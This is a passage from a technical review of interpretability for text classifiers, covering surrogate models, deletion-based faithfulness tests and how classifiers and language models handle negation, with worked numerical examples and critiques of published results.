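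Over 30 runs on SST-2, the formulas averaged 0.950 on both AUC and macro-F1 (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes). On 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 topics, the averages were 0.878 for AUC and 0.776 for macro-F1. For the formula selected on SST-2, the paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.979 and an AUC of 0.941. These two numbers can't both be right if the classes are of roughly equal size, because a macro-F1 of 0.979 means so few texts are misclassified that the AUC would have to be at least 0.95.

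The selected formula for SST-2 uses 31 dimensions and 56 arithmetic operations, 26 of which are multiplications or divisions. Increasing dimension 687 almost always moves the probability in one direction, and increasing dimension 112 moves it in the other. Dimension 459, the third most important, has no consistent direction. Khorshidi and colleagues conclude that two nearly linear dimensions carry most of the signal and that a third adds nonlinear corrections. However, they measured whether the effects were monotone, and a monotone effect can be far from linear. The third dimension's contribution is 85% as large as the first's, so this correction isn't small. The main results don't include a plain weighted sum of the same dimensions, which would show how much the products and quotients add.

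Even a perfectly linear formula of this kind would be hard to read. Dimensions 687 and 112 are also the two most important for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, so neither can simply stand for positive or negative sentiment. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a dimension to words in the text requires another explanation method.

### Measures computed by rules

People can define more readable features themselves, such as the 61 measures of school essays that Hemenway and Wolfe computed by rules. The fidelity of their global linear surrogates of DeBERTa depended on how they summarised these measures:

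| Summary of the 61 measures | R² across six DeBERTa models |
| --- | --- |
| Averages under six headings, such as cohesion and grammar | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Averages of clusters of correlated measures | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Scores from a factor analysis | 0.43 to 0.86 |

The clusters probably lose some fidelity because the clustering method treats two measures as similar even when they are strongly negatively correlated. Averaging two such measures cancels most of the information they share. Factor scores can avoid this by giving the two measures opposite signs.

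The names of such features can also mislead. The measure labelled "average word frequency" is based on word length, not on how common the words are. A word counts as "sophisticated" if it is on a list or has more than eight letters. Hemenway and Wolfe warn about both, but a reader who sees only a table of weights would miss the warnings.

### Factors named by the language model

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) get the features from the language model itself. They prompt it to classify a text, state a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with an importance weight for each. They repeat this ten times and have the model condense the resulting 50 factors to five. They then change the five weights at random, return them to the model with the text, and record the new probability. After 50 such changes, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the stated probability from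 the weights.

The surrogate is local, since every text has its own factors and coefficients. It's fitted to the classifier's outputs on prompts that keep the text fixed and change only the numbers. A coefficient therefore measures how the stated probability changes when the prompt assigns more importance to, say, the acting, rather than how it would change if the review described better acting.

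Chen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on film reviews, on prompts that look harmful but may not be, and on hate speech. They also fitted word-based LIME surrogates to the models' stated probabilities. The average R² values were:

| Language model | Film reviews: LAMP / LIME | Seemingly harmful prompts: LAMP / LIME | Hate speech: LAMP / LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.46 |
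| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.21 |

LIME has the higher R² in seven of the twelve comparisons and LAMP in three. The two surrogates explain responses to different changes, and LIME usually has many more features, so these results don't fairly compare words with concepts. LAMP's R² values are also low in absolute terms. Fitting five features to 50 values of pure noise gives an average R² of about 0.10 on those same values, so the hate speech results are only a little better than chance.

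A low R² doesn't prove that the response is nonlinear. R² can also be low because many stated probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and hardly move. For film reviews with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, R² was 0.39 to 0.59, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the rest. A statistical test found no evidence against linearity in 466 of 529 surrogates, although it could easily miss nonlinearity because the points were few and noisy. If the response is linear, most of the unexplained variation must be randomness in the model's answers, which no surrogate could reproduce. Repeating the same prompt with unchanged weights would show how large this randomness is.

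Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the texts to emphasise or play down certain factors, then used the surrogates to predict the probabilities for the rewritten versions. The mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, and the predictions correlated with the stated probabilities at 0.70 to 0.99. These results look much better than the R² values, partly because they compare different texts, so most of the variation is between positive and negative reviews rather than between versions of the same review. The comparison lacks a useful baseline, which would be to predict that each rewritten text keeps its original probability.

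The rewriting test doesn't show that words are poor features either. On film reviews, word-based SHAP, which also attributes a prediction to its inputs, had errors of 0.010 to 0.029, compared with 0.009 to 0.043 for LAMP, but it did worse than LAMP on the other two datasets. LIME's errors on film reviews were 0.36 to 0.72, worse than always predicting 0.5. Its surrogate was fitted without a penalty to only 50 variants, and most film reviews contain more than 50 different words, so there was too little data to determine the weights.

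### Prototype sentences

ProtoSurE, the method in *Learning to Explain*, uses similarity to typical sentences as its features. It splits a text into sentences and uses a separate neural encoder to embed them. It then measures each embedding's similarity to 10 to 100 prototypes, which start as the centres of clusters of training sentences. A linear model weights each similarity for each class, and the sentence scores add up to the text's score.

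This is a global surrogate, trained on the language model's own answers. It agreed with them on these shares of texts:

| Language model | IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | Hotel reviews, 2 classes | DBPedia topics, 4 classes | Consumer complaints, 4 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
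| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

The average is 89.6%. The consumer complaints figures for the two Llama models are uncertain, because other tables in the same paper give 86.2% and 87.4%. Hotel reviews tend to be positive, so the hotel figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a constant answer would agree with the classifier.

Agreement is lowest for the smallest language model, particularly on DBPedia, where the task is to tell people, animals, buildings and natural places apart. One likely reason is that the encoder already separates these topics well. A surrogate built on it can easily match a language model that is nearly always right, but is less able to reproduce a weaker model's mistakes. One could test this explanation by training the same architecture on the true labels and measuring its agreement with each language model, as in Gao and colleagues' control.

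Only the last stage of ProtoSurE is linear. The encoder is a neural network, and the method also trains an attention layer that combines the words of each sentence. This layer uses scores for how much each word affected the language model's output, computed from the model's gradients. Leaving these scores out lowers average agreement by less than one percentage point. The number of prototypes also has little effect. For Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, agreement rises from 96.7% with 10 prototypes to 98.2% with 100. Most of the agreement evidently comes from the encoder.

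### Where the nonlinearity goes

A weighted sum adds contributions from separate units, and richer features make those units larger. With a bag of words, each unit is a word, so all interactions between words are lost. In Emb-GAM, each unit is a short phrase, and the language model can capture any interaction within it. In ProtoSurE, each unit is a sentence, so "not" and "good" can interact if they are in the same sentence, but two sentences can affect each other only through the scores taken from the language model.

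Enlarging the unit further would bring fidelity close to 100% but make the surrogate uninterpretable. If Emb-GAM treated each text as one long phrase, it would be a linear layer on top of BERT's embedding of the whole text, which is almost what the fine-tuned classifier is. Its only readable weight would be the score of the whole text. High fidelity alone therefore can't show that one set of features explains a classifier better than another.

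Some explanation is already lost when the features are sentences. In an example from *Learning to Explain*, a hotel guest complains about a breakfast of a few cold pastries but praises the coffee. The sentence has a similarity of 0.75 to a prototype called "Breakfast", whose weight for the positive class is 0.60, so it adds 0.45 to the positive score. A reader can check the multiplication and see that breakfast counted in the hotel's favour. The weight doesn't show whether the encoder represented the complaint, or how the score would have changed without the praise for the coffee.

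Features differ in how much of this checking a person can do. Anyone can see whether a review contains "dull" or, given the formula, compute the share of long words. But a neural network has to compute a similarity of 0.75 or the embedding of "not very". Fitting a words-only surrogate to the same classifier and reporting both fidelities can show the trade-off between fidelity and ease of checking. If words reproduced 60% of the variance in the logits and prototypes 90%, the extra 30 points would depend on computations inside the encoder that the surrogate's weights don't explain.

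## Ablation tests of what the surrogate says matters

A surrogate can match every output of a classifier and still give weight to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose "special" and "effects" again always occur together in the query texts, and the classifier's logit starts at −3 and rises by 2 for each of the words "great", "funny" and "effects". Surrogates that give "special" and "effects" weights of 0 and 2, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all match every logit. All three have perfect agreement, R² and fidelity AUC, even on new texts, as long as the two words stay together. Finding out which word the classifier responds to requires an ablation. This means removing words, features or, as in some studies of negation, parts of a network, and measuring how the output changes.

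This problem has affected the public controversy over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Race could therefore improve a linear fit even if COMPAS never uses it directly.

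An explanation can also omit a feature that the classifier uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, and tests its effect on experts in law and criminal justice. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust a bail classifier if they saw a misleading explanation without race and gender than if they saw the classifier's actual rules, which used both. The explanations were sets of rules, but a weighted sum can also replace a feature with others that correlate with it.

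### Deleting words and querying the classifier again

The most direct test deletes the words with the largest surrogate weights from a text and runs the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used scores for this. Let p(x) be the classifier's probability for the class it originally chose, r the selected words, and x∖r the text without them:

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)
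- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier becomes less confident without the selected words. Sufficiency is low if the classifier stays confident with only those words, so a lower sufficiency score is better.

Take "A great cast, a dull plot and a wonderful ending", which the neural classifier gave a logit of 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. The surrogate's two largest positive weights are 1.9 for "wonderful" and 1.6 for "great". Suppose further queries give these results:

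| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| Whole sentence | 0.90 |
| Without "great" and "wonderful" | 0.20 |
| Only "great" and "wonderful" | 0.95 |
| Without two random words (average) | 0.82 |
| Only two random words (average) | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.70, compared with 0.08 for random pairs of words, and sufficiency is −0.05, compared with 0.35. The random pairs show how much of the drop comes from removing any two of the ten words.

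The random deletions must be the same size as the selected ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches its random baseline to the average number of distinct tokens that the explanations remove. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion scores can be unfair to methods that remove different amounts of information. Random deletions often remove words like "a" and "and", so a stricter control would delete adjectives that the surrogate did not select.

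DeYoung and colleagues averaged both scores over deletions of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, LIME's ordering had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random orderings, and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330. LIME did better than random orderings on both scores in all seven datasets. However, LIME fits its surrogate to texts with deleted words, and this test also deletes words. The test would be harder for a global surrogate fitted to whole reviews.

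Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words the surrogate selects, but its weights also predict how much the logit will change when words are deleted. Deleting "great" and "wonderful" should lower the logit by 1.6 + 1.9 = 3.5, and the classifier's logit fell by 3.6, from 2.2 to about −1.4. Explanation infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes over many such deletions. It also penalizes a surrogate that splits the weight equally between "special" and "effects", which predicts a drop of 1 for deleting either word when the actual drop is 0 or 2.

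Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "I was never bored. Superb." a probability of 0.95. Without "never" it gives 0.50, and without "superb" 0.75. It gives "never" alone 0.40 and "superb" alone 0.97. An explanation that selects "never" has the better comprehensiveness (0.45 against 0.20), but one that selects "superb" has the better sufficiency (−0.02 against 0.55). Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of score by the purpose of the explanation. Infidelity is the closest match for someone who wants to read a surrogate's weights as effects on the logit.

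A drop well above the random level shows that the classifier's output depends on the deleted words in those texts. A small drop doesn't show that the classifier ignores them, because a review may contain both "superb" and "brilliant", either of which is enough for a positive prediction. A good score also doesn't mean that the surrogate has found the best evidence. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared LIME with a search that tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. With equal computation, the random search had better sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

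### ProtoSurE's deletion scores

*Learning to Explain* applied deletion tests to ProtoSurE, the surrogate built on prototype sentences. The tests deleted whole sentences and compared ProtoSurE with methods that score individual tokens. Integrated gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank input to the text. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with padding, and SHAP averages a token's effect over many subsets of the others. These are the averages over four language models and four datasets:

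| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decisions changed by deleting the top sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoSurE | 0.235 | 0.131 | 18.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.164 | 0.141 | 15.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.155 | 0.144 | 15.3% |
| SHAP | 0.153 | 0.165 | 13.4% |

ProtoSurE's 16 individual results actually average 0.227 for comprehensiveness and 0.139 for sufficiency. With this correction, it still leads in comprehensiveness, but its lead in sufficiency nearly disappears. The two scores also sometimes rank methods differently. For Mistral-7B on film reviews, ProtoSurE scored much better than integrated gradients on comprehensiveness (0.365 against 0.162) but worse on sufficiency (0.152 against 0.098).

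The paper reports no random deletions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.235 would come from deleting sentences at random. The comparison may also favour ProtoSurE, which scores sentences directly. The other methods average token scores over each sentence, so a long sentence with one decisive word can get a low score. Although ProtoSurE did best, its sentence scores were only weakly related to the effects of deleting each sentence separately, with an average rank correlation of 0.105.

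### Removing features and refitting the surrogate

Another kind of ablation changes only the surrogate. It removes a group of features, refits the remaining weights to the same classifier outputs, and measures the fall in fidelity AUC on held-out texts. The control removes random groups with the same number of features and similar frequencies.

In the example with "special" and "effects", suppose that "great", "funny" and the pair each occur independently in half of the texts, and that the classifier labels a text positive if it contains at least two of the three.

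| Removed before refitting | Fidelity AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 |
| "special" | 1 |
| "effects" | 1 |
| "special" and "effects" | 0.875 |

Removing either "special" or "effects" doesn't lower the surrogate's fidelity, because refitting shifts the removed word's weight to the other. Removing both lowers it, because "great" and "funny" alone can't rank all the texts correctly. Refitting therefore shows that the pair matters to the surrogate's fidelity, but not which word the classifier uses. If "effects" had never been in the vocabulary, removing "special" would lower fidelity by the full 0.125, even though the classifier ignores "special".

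Statisticians call this kind of test LOCO, for "leave out covariates". *Feature Importance* (2023) defines it for regression as E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²], the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without feature j. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) explains that this value is near zero when the removed feature is highly correlated with the rest. *iLOCO* (2025) therefore also removes features in pairs. If removing both features has a large effect but removing either one alone has a small effect, it treats this as a sign that the features are important but correlated.

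*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that a non-zero result means the feature contains information about the target that the other features lack, provided the models with and without the feature are both the best possible predictors. Here the target is the classifier's output. A linear surrogate is usually not the best possible predictor, so removing a word can also reduce fidelity because the word was compensating for an interaction, as race may have done in the linear model of COMPAS.

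### A fake-news corpus without its strongest words

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, removed the top-weighted words from a linear model of a popular fake-news corpus. The model is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, trained on the true labels. It is therefore not a surrogate, and the experiment tests the corpus, not a neural classifier. All the real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma ranked single words by the absolute size of their weights and removed the top ones from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase containing them:

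| Words removed | F1 on test articles |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The first words removed included "said", "video", "washington" and "image". Verma concludes that the model detects a diffuse editorial style that can't be removed word by word. The small loss supports this, although the shortfall from a perfect score grew fourfold, from 0.019 to 0.074. Verma doesn't report removing random words for comparison, but limiting the model to its 5,000 most frequent features gave an F1 of 0.9835, which suggests that the loss comes from these particular words and not from having a smaller vocabulary.

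The audit also shows how well other features can compensate for a lost one. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so it is nearly enough to separate the two classes by itself. Yet removing it before training lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9886. A model can therefore rely heavily on a feature even if removing that feature and retraining lowers F1 only slightly.

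Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on the same articles. Applying the refitting test to DistilBERT would mean fitting the linear model to its outputs and recording fidelity AUC instead of F1. A small fall in AUC would still show only that other words can predict DistilBERT's outputs. Finding out whether DistilBERT responds to "said" would require deleting the word from its input.

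### Texts that nobody would write

The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce unnatural texts, on which the classifier may behave differently. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, the 2020 paper that proposes sentences as the units of explanation, describes a hypothetical sentiment classifier that is right about every natural text but gives the opposite answer when the verb is missing. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" reverses its decision, so "was" looks decisive.

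Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained classifier, the deletion certainly caused the change in output, but readers expect the change to reflect something the classifier learned from data. Its response to unfamiliar texts depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then tests it by replacing each word with BERT's mask token. Every score depends on the output for an input containing only the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

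*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that these responses can be manipulated by detecting texts with deletions and changing the model's output for them. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2%.

Random deletions are a partial safeguard, because they also produce unnatural texts. Subtracting their effect removes the effect shared by all deletions of that size, but not the effect specific to losing a verb. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a related approach that keeps inputs closer to normal ones by limiting the size of deletions and removing a random part of the selected features.

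Instead of just deleting words, the analyst can replace them with words that a language model proposes to fit the gap, and average the classifier's output over these replacements. Hase and colleagues compared this with four other ways of removing random tokens, using accuracy on the altered texts to measure how familiar those texts were to the classifier. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or hid tokens from the attention layers. With plausible replacements, it was often more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method. The comparison may be unfair to replacement, because a new word can lower accuracy by changing the meaning of the text rather than by making it look odd. This could happen if a language model fills "a ___ plot" with "great".

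Retraining the classifier is a more thorough remedy. In ROAR, researchers remove the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new classifier on what is left. The shortened texts are then familiar to the new classifier, but it can switch to correlated words, so the result reflects the data more than the original classifier. Hase and colleagues instead trained classifiers on ordinary texts together with copies that had most of their tokens randomly removed. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of only 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with deletions by up to 22.9 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.36, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original score. The method suits people who are building a classifier, but it can't be used to audit an existing one, because the retrained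 classifier is a different model and needs its own surrogate.

Deleting whole sentences needs no retraining. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* deleted either one sentence or the same number of scattered words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Deleting words shifted the distribution of BERT's embeddings about twice as far (8.6 compared with 4.1). The paper also fitted local linear surrogates to the presence of sentences and tested whether they could find the sentence that answered a question. These sentence surrogates scored 88.6 out of 100 after ten classifier queries per text, while LIME scored 37.7 after ten and 58.0 after a hundred. More natural texts may explain part of this advantage, but having fewer combinations also helps, since a passage with five sentences has 32 subsets of sentences, while one with 138 words has about 10⁴¹ subsets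 of words.

For a bag-of-words surrogate, the analyst can delete a sentence, add up the weights of the words that disappear with it, and compare the total with the change in the classifier's logit. This tests the weights on fairly natural texts, although RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, still represented texts with a missing sentence noticeably differently from complete ones. The test doesn't work for one-sentence reviews, and it can't check the weights of "special" and "effects" separately if the two words always occur in the same sentence.

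## Negation in classifiers and in their surrogates

A bag-of-words surrogate can't reproduce a negator that lowers some scores and raises others, but not every classifier treats negators this way. If a classifier ignores "not", a surrogate that gives the word a weight of zero matches it exactly. If a classifier treats "not" as one more negative word and lowers every score by the same amount, a negative weight matches it exactly too. Negation costs fidelity only when the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. Here are the logits that three invented classifiers give to four short sentences about a film's acting:

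| What the classifier does with "not" | "good" | "not good" | "bad" | "not bad" | Unavoidable error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses the opinion | 3.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Treats it as a negative word | 3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The last column shows the error of the best weighted sum of the words on each of the four sentences. This error is a quarter of the difference between the effect of "not" on "good" and its effect on "bad". For the first classifier, these effects are −5.0 and +3.5, so the difference is 8.5 and the error is 2.1. A surrogate can reproduce the second classifier's scores exactly, even though that classifier is badly wrong about "not bad".

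Neural classifiers with similar accuracy can differ a lot here. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generated short test sentences from templates and ran them through three commercial sentiment systems and fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system got wrong:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
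| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

BERT was 92.7% accurate on SST-2 and RoBERTa 94.8%. Despite these similar accuracies, a surrogate that scores the sentence about the plane as negative because of "awful" would agree with BERT on most sentences of that kind and disagree with RoBERTa on most of them. An analyst therefore can't predict how much fidelity a surrogate will lose from the classifier's accuracy. The commercial systems date from 2019, so their failure rates are out of date.

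### How a recurrent network reads "not"

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found that recurrent sentiment networks mostly add up positive and negative words, but they did not explain how the networks handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied these phrases in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), using a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a relative of the LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

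The shuffling experiment also limits how closely a bag-of-words surrogate can match the GRU. Such a surrogate gives a review and its shuffled copy the same score. If shuffling lowers accuracy by 4 points, the GRU must have changed its decision on at least 4% of the reviews, and for each of these the surrogate must disagree with it on either the original or the copy. The surrogate therefore disagrees with the GRU on at least 2% of the originals and copies combined, whatever its weights. This argument sets no limit for the original reviews alone, which are the ones that matter in practice.

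Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first trained a network on an artificial language to see what negators do inside it. The language had five opinion words with values from −2 to 2, an intensifier that doubled the next word's value, and a negator that reversed the values of the next four words. Opinion words moved the network's hidden state along a line, as in the 2019 study. The intensifier and the negator pushed it off the line, to places where the network responded differently to the next word.

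They then looked for words with this effect in the Yelp network. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much reading the word changed the derivatives of the next state with respect to the next word. Most words changed them very little. The exceptions included "not", "never", "very", "definitely", and "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where these modifiers pushed the state, with negators on one side of the plane and intensifiers on the other. This push decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Ten words after a negator, about 2% of the faster-decaying component and about 10% of the slower one remain.

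An ablation supports this account. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step, the network still added up opinion words normally but no longer reversed their sentiment after "not". Accuracy fell about as much as it did with shuffled words, while removing random directions had a negligible effect.

### A bag of words with fading modifiers

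Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built what they had found into a bag-of-words model:

logit = b + Σₜ [β(wₜ) + gₜ γ(wₜ)]

Here wₜ is the word at position t and β(wₜ) is its ordinary weight. The second weight, γ(wₜ), applies only after a modifier, and gₜ measures how strongly earlier modifiers still act at position t. A modifier d words back contributes α·exp(−d/τ) to gₜ, where α is its strength and τ its duration. The model gives each word three extra weights, but the published formula multiplies all three by the same gₜ, so they are equivalent to a single weight.

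For example, suppose "not" has a strength of −3 and a duration of 4 words, both weights are 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the intercept is 0. Directly after "not", gₜ is −3 × e^(−0.25) = −2.34, so "not good" scores 1 − 2.34 = −1.34 and "not bad" scores 1.34. "Good" contributes −0.42 when it comes three words after "not" and 0.14 when it comes five words after. The impossibility proof for word weights doesn't apply to this model, because "not" no longer contributes a fixed amount.

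In the simplest version, γ equals β, so "not" multiplies the weight of every following word by the same factor. If "terrible" has a weight of −3, "not terrible" scores 4.0, four times as much as "good". Separate weights can correct this by giving "terrible" a smaller γ, which is probably one reason why they improved accuracy:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
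| With modifiers, γ equal to β | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers, separate γ | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, separate γ, and position effects | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 89.43% |

The position effects give extra emphasis to words near the beginning and end of a review, as the GRU does. On Yelp, the full model closes 91% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. The version in which γ equals β closes about half of the gap and adds only 800 numbers (a strength and a duration for each of 400 modifiers). A separate weight for every modifier-word pair would add 36 million numbers, because the vocabulary has 90,000 words.

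On IMDB, the bag of words was 0.16 points less accurate than the GRU, 0.04 points more accurate than the update-gate network, and 2.12 points less accurate than the LSTM. Differences this small don't show that the networks ignored negation, because a network can gain accuracy by interpreting "not bad" correctly and lose as much by overfitting elsewhere.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained all the bag-of-words models on the true labels, so the 91% doesn't measure fidelity to the GRU. Fitting the same formula to the GRU's logits would make it a surrogate. Once the strengths and durations are fixed, the formula is a weighted sum with two readable weights per word. The modifier analysis gives some reason to expect a good fit. There is less reason to expect one for a transformer, because attention can connect a negator to a word at any distance.

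Local surrogates can also include interactions, chosen separately for each text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a positive prediction negative, so methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. A reader might conclude that "fails" by itself makes a positive prediction more likely. SPEX searches for the few combinations of words that matter most, and finds "never fails" as a pair. On long inputs from three datasets, its surrogates reproduced the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than word-by-word methods did. But with the paper's settings, explaining a 1,000-word text takes tens of thousands of classifier queries.

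### Most negators leave the sentiment word alone

Negators often don't reverse an opinion word, although the earlier calculation with 10% negated texts assumed that they always do. For example, "I had not read the book, but the film is wonderful" contains a negator and is plainly positive.

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) provide some evidence of how often this happens. They trained four models on the labels of six English datasets of news, tweets and reviews: a linear bag-of-words classifier, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions), BERT, and a classifier based on ELMo, an earlier pretrained language model. BERT was more accurate than the bag-of-words classifier on all six datasets, by 2.1 to 21.4 points. They then collected the test sentences that all four models misclassified and removed those with incorrect labels. Of the 836 that remained,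 they marked 97 as containing negation.

In a comparison of misclassified and correctly classified sentences containing negation, no particular negator stood out as difficult. The average distance between the negator and the sentiment word was almost the same, at 2.7 words in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 in the others. Negators that applied to a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", were more common in the misclassified sentences, but still rare (8% against 3%).

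The large difference was in whether the negator affected the sentiment word. It did not in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negators. If so, a bag-of-words surrogate with a small weight for "not" would match the classifiers on most negated sentences.

The selection of sentences weakens this inference, however. The collection includes only sentences that the bag-of-words model also misclassified, and a bag of words is especially likely to fail when a negator reverses an opinion. That alone would raise the share of sentences with reversed opinions. The collection also excludes every sentence that BERT classified correctly and the bag of words did not, which is where a surrogate is most likely to lose fidelity.

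A classifier's training data affects how much negation it handles. Barnes and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 155,019 labelled phrases from film reviews, instead of the 8,544 whole sentences those phrases came from. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% on the difficult sentences with negation, and from 23.0% to 31.1% on all the difficult sentences. Some improvement was inevitable, because the collection includes only film-review sentences that the first BERT had failed on. The larger gain on negation still suggests that training on phrase labels teaches a classifier to combine words. A bag-of-words surrogate would probably be less faithful to the better-trained BERT than to the first.

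### Negation in recent language models

Many text classifiers are now prompted large language models, and studies from 2026 show that negation often changes their scores without changing their answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added. For each pair, it compared the logits of two answers, one correct for the affirmative prompt and the other for the negated prompt. The models preferred the correct answer on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negator shifted the logits towards the correct answer for the negated prompt.

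A surrogate that ignored "not" would therefore match these models' choices on about half of the negated prompts, but it would miss a shift in the logits on almost all of them.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the wrong answers to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept. Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. They also found evidence that the models form a representation of the whole negated phrase in the middle layers. After "not gas", for example, attention outputs promoted "solid". They found promotion of words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples and suppression of the original concept in over 30%.

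The problem persists in newer commercial models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then inserted a negator. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had given with high confidence. Some of the repetition may occur because the negated questions are odd. Hardly anyone asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat "not" as a mistake.

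Yoon and colleagues examined Gemma 3-12B most closely, and found that negators shifted its internal state in much the same direction regardless of the question. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In the GRU, "not" also shifts the state in a characteristic direction, which changes how the network processes other words.

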